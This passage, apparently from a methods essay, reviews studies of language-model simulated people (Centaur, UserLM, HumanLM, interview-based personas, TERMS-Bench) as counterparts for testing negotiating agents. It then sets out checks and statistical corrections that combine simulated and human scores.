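A simulated person can also drift out of character during a conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play students with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models rated the students' symptoms after every four turns. Repeating the full description of the student reduced the drift by 35 to 38%, and a short reminder by 22 to 27%. The best method, which used a second model to write specific instructions about whatever behaviour had faded, reduced it by 87%.

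That last figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the second model saw the raters' score for each symptom, and those same scores determined the result. The target was also the simulated student's own behaviour in the first four turns, not a real student's. The experiment shows how to keep a character stable, which would help in a long negotiation, but a stable character can still behave unlike a real student.

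### Models trained on people's choices and conversations

A more ambitious correction is to train the simulator on what people have done. *Centaur* (2024) describes a language model trained on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. The model predicted choices by people and in experiments outside its training data better than specialised theories of cognition did. It also showed a human-like range of strategies when it ran on its own in three tasks.

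*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) disputes that the model can stand in for participants. Across three tasks, the model predicted people's next choices well, but the behaviour it produced on its own differed systematically from theirs.

The two results are compatible because prediction is easier than simulation. Suppose someone repeats their last move 95% of the time. A program that always predicts the last move is right 95% of the time, because it is given the person's real move after each prediction. But if the program generates its own moves, it never switches, while the person switches 5% of the time. A counterpart in a strategic test has to generate its own moves, so its accuracy at predicting a person's next move is the wrong measure. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) reports that data from Centaur-like models is often hard to distinguish from human data, but recommends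 continually checking simulators against new people. In the 11–20 game, Centaur's choices were closer to the students' than GPT-4's were, but still far from matching them.

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM on the users' side of real conversations with ChatGPT. It predicted the words of users outside its training data much better than ordinary models did, including users in a separate collection of conversations. When UserLM played a user seeking help with mathematics and programming problems, GPT-4o solved 57.4% of them. GPT-4o solved 74.6% when another copy of itself played the user.

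The researchers regard the lower score as more realistic, but no human users tried these problems with the agent. UserLM passed on only about 76% of the information in its instructions, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. It also often added requirements that weren't in the instructions, such as a specific function name. Some of the agent's failures may therefore have come from missing information or invented requirements. The comparison with real customers in τ-bench supports this, since UserLM's errors caused conversations to fail far more or far less often than people's errors did.

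A model can also learn to write like people without learning to decide like them. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained one simulator to imitate the exact words of online comments and reviews. It picked up people's tone but often took the opposite position. In a bargaining test, such a simulator might sound like the person it simulates but refuse a deal that person would have accepted.

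HumanLM instead learns to describe the attitude behind a reply, including the person's goal, emotion and stance. A judge model compares each description with what the person wrote, and training rewards closer matches. HumanLM scored 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with real responses, compared with 9.5 for the untrained model, so it still missed most of what people said.

The researchers also tested HumanLM on 111 people it had not been fitted to. Each person answered a few questions about their values, wrote a reply to a Reddit post, and compared it with replies from three simulators. HumanLM's reply was the closest for 41.4% of them, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. This is a proper test on new people, but it covers only a single comment on a post, where nobody was trying to change the writer's mind or get a better price.

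### Simulators built from interviews

Other researchers build a separate simulated person for each real one. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people in depth and gave each transcript to a model, which then answered a large social survey as that person. The simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants did when they retook the survey two weeks later. For example, if a typical person repeated 80% of their answers, the simulation would have matched 68%. In a similar study with 2,058 people, Toubia and colleagues reached 88% on experiments in behavioural economics.

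This method bases the differences among its simulated people on a real population, which is a clear advantage over inventing personas. The studies tested the simulations on new questions, but they compared only answers to fixed questions, and only for the people who had supplied the interviews. To find out whether the simulations can serve as counterparts, researchers would need to have the interviewed people bargain with an agent, then check whether their simulated versions make the same concessions.

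### A program that bargains and a model that talks

An explicit program can make the counterpart's decisions instead of a language model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take this approach in TERMS-Bench, the test they present in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. Each simulated buyer or seller has a private limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The program decides whether to accept an offer, make a new one or leave, and a language model then puts the decision into words. The model can't change the decision, so an agent can't get a discount by flattering it.

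Leaving out some random noise, a seller's next price is

last price − λ × (last price − limit),

where λ is larger for more urgent or conciliatory sellers. With a limit of $200, a last price of $240 and λ at 0.25, the seller asks for $230, and then for $222.50 if λ stays the same. The program is more likely to accept an offer if it is generous, if the seller is in a hurry or if the deadline is near, and it never accepts one beyond the seller's limit.

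Since the researchers know the rules, they can calculate a near-ideal strategy and see how far each agent falls short. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 13 agents, averaging 69% of the possible gain in negotiations where a deal was possible. GPT-4o mini got 19%, less than a simple program that conceded a fixed percentage each time. All 13 agents earned less when the counterpart's messages revealed its real stance than when the messages were uninformative, a weakness that would be hard to spot against an ordinary simulated person.

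The researchers leave comparing the program with real negotiators for later work. When they replaced the invented prices with Amazon prices, eleven agents ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90), but the counterpart still followed the same rules. Some of those rules probably favour aggressive agents. For instance, the program can't walk out during the first few rounds, whereas an insulted homeowner can. A transparent counterpart may be as unlike people as an opaque one. The scripted listener that lowered o3's persuasion score by 45 points was entirely transparent, and the Bayesian listener's more elaborate rules hardly improved its match to people's beliefs.

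### How to check a simulator

Hullman and colleagues object to a common way of validating simulations, in which researchers show that a model matches people in one experiment and then treat it as a replacement for people in similar ones. For the replacement to be safe, they argue, the model must not have trained on the scenarios in question, and its errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

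Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee the second condition. In one demonstration they cite, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but a statistical analysis using them produced an estimate that was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to what the researcher is comparing, for example if a simulator inflates one agent's score and deflates another's.

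A check should therefore begin by describing the target population and the decision that depends on the score. "People" is too vague, since the same simulated customers in τ-bench predicted the agent's success much better for some groups of Americans than for others. The description should also cover what is at stake for these people and whether they will know they are dealing with an AI.

The next step is to compare the behaviour of simulated and real people in three ways. Comparing their averages shows whether the simulated people concede or cooperate too much. Comparing the spread shows whether they are too alike, but only after researchers subtract the variation that luck would produce among identical players. Comparing responses shows whether they react as real people do to a low offer, a betrayal or a repeated argument. Researchers should create these situations deliberately, because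 a polite agent may never make an insulting offer, and the check would then miss how the simulator reacts to one. The simulated people should also play whole games by themselves, for the reason Centaur's results illustrate.

Another check that takes little extra work is to replace the model behind the simulator. If an agent's score or rank changes a lot, at most one of the simulators can be right. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence that they are right, because models can share the same errors, as they did when judging arguments from ChangeMyView.

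After that, people have to play some of the tasks with the same agent. The sample should be random and include tasks that look easy or hopeless in simulation. To compare results by difficulty, researchers should sort the tasks using one set of simulated runs and measure the gap with another. Otherwise, regression to the mean will create spurious differences. A second group of people is useful as a benchmark because the calibration error is only meaningful when compared with the error between two groups of people. No simulator should have to match one group better than another group does.

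The last step is to check whether the agents rank in the same order with real people as with simulated ones. The agents should use noticeably different strategies, and one of them should be crude, like the program that only repeated its claim. Small differences take many conversations to detect. If two agents succeed about 64% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference between them requires roughly 1,450 human conversations per agent. A 15-point difference requires about 160 per agent. Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce these numbers.

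Simulated people can still be useful before a simulator has passed all these checks. Hullman and colleagues discuss using them to find promising ideas, which researchers then test on people, but warn that models produce many false leads. In a large replication study, models showed significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. A developer who uses simulated customers to look for faults in an agent can tolerate false leads better than a scientist can, because the developer loses only the time spent investigating them.

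### Combining simulated and human scores

When a simulator is informative but biased, a small human sample can correct a large simulated one. Hullman and colleagues explain several versions of this method, and Vaccaro and Curhan recommend it for research on negotiation. The simplest version is

mixed estimate = mean simulated score on all tasks + mean (human score − simulated score) on the sample.

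Suppose an agent succeeds in 78% of 1,000 tasks with simulated people. Real and simulated people then both play another 100 tasks drawn at random from the same pool, and the agent succeeds in 64% of them with real people. If it also succeeds in 78% of them with simulated people, the correction is −14 points and the estimate is 64%. If it succeeds in 80% with simulated people, these 100 tasks were probably a little easier than average. The correction is then −16 points, and the estimate falls to 62%.

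With a random sample, the correction removes the simulator's average bias, however large it is. But it also adds noise of its own. Let h and s be the standard deviations of the human and simulated outcomes, and r the correlation between them across tasks. For n shared tasks and N others,

SE² = s²/N + (h² + s² − 2rhs)/n.

Here h is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 and s is √(0.78 × 0.22) ≈ 0.414. The 100 human results alone have a standard error of 0.48/√100, or 4.8 points. If the outcomes correlate at 0.6, the mixed estimate's standard error is

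√(0.00017 + 0.00163) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 points.

At a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 5.8 points, so adding 1,000 simulated conversations makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the simulator helps only if the correlation is above about 0.47. If the 1,000 included the 100 shared tasks, the two standard errors would be slightly smaller, at 4.1 and 5.6 points.

A refinement prevents a poor simulator from doing harm. It starts from the human average and adjusts it by only a fraction λ of the difference between the simulated scores on the two sets of tasks:

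estimate = human mean − λ × (simulated mean on the shared tasks − simulated mean on the other tasks).

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple version, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. The best value depends on the correlation r, and is about 0.63 when r is 0.6 and 0.21 when r is 0.2.

| Correlation | Tasks with the same outcome | Standard error, simple version | Standard error, best λ | Human conversations needed for the same precision as best λ |
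|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 82% | 4.2 points | 3.9 points | 149 |
| 0.35 | 72% | 5.3 points | 4.5 points | 113 |
| 0.2 | 66% | 5.8 points | 4.7 points | 104 |

Researchers have to estimate λ from the data, so the real gain can be slightly smaller. They can increase the correlation cheaply by running the simulator several times on each task and averaging the scores.

So far, the gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of about 13%. In another study, the gain was up to 14% for two large surveys with 100 human responses each. For a simple average with ten simulated results for every human one, a 13% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, the middle row of the table. The gains are limited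 partly because people don't always give the same answer twice.

The method also depends on how researchers collect the human sample. If they choose tasks for convenience, or adjust the simulator until it fits those 100 results, the correction will be wrong for the remaining tasks. If they recruit paid volunteers, the estimate describes only that group. The correction applies to only one agent. A new version may have a different score gap, so it needs its own sample of conversations with people.
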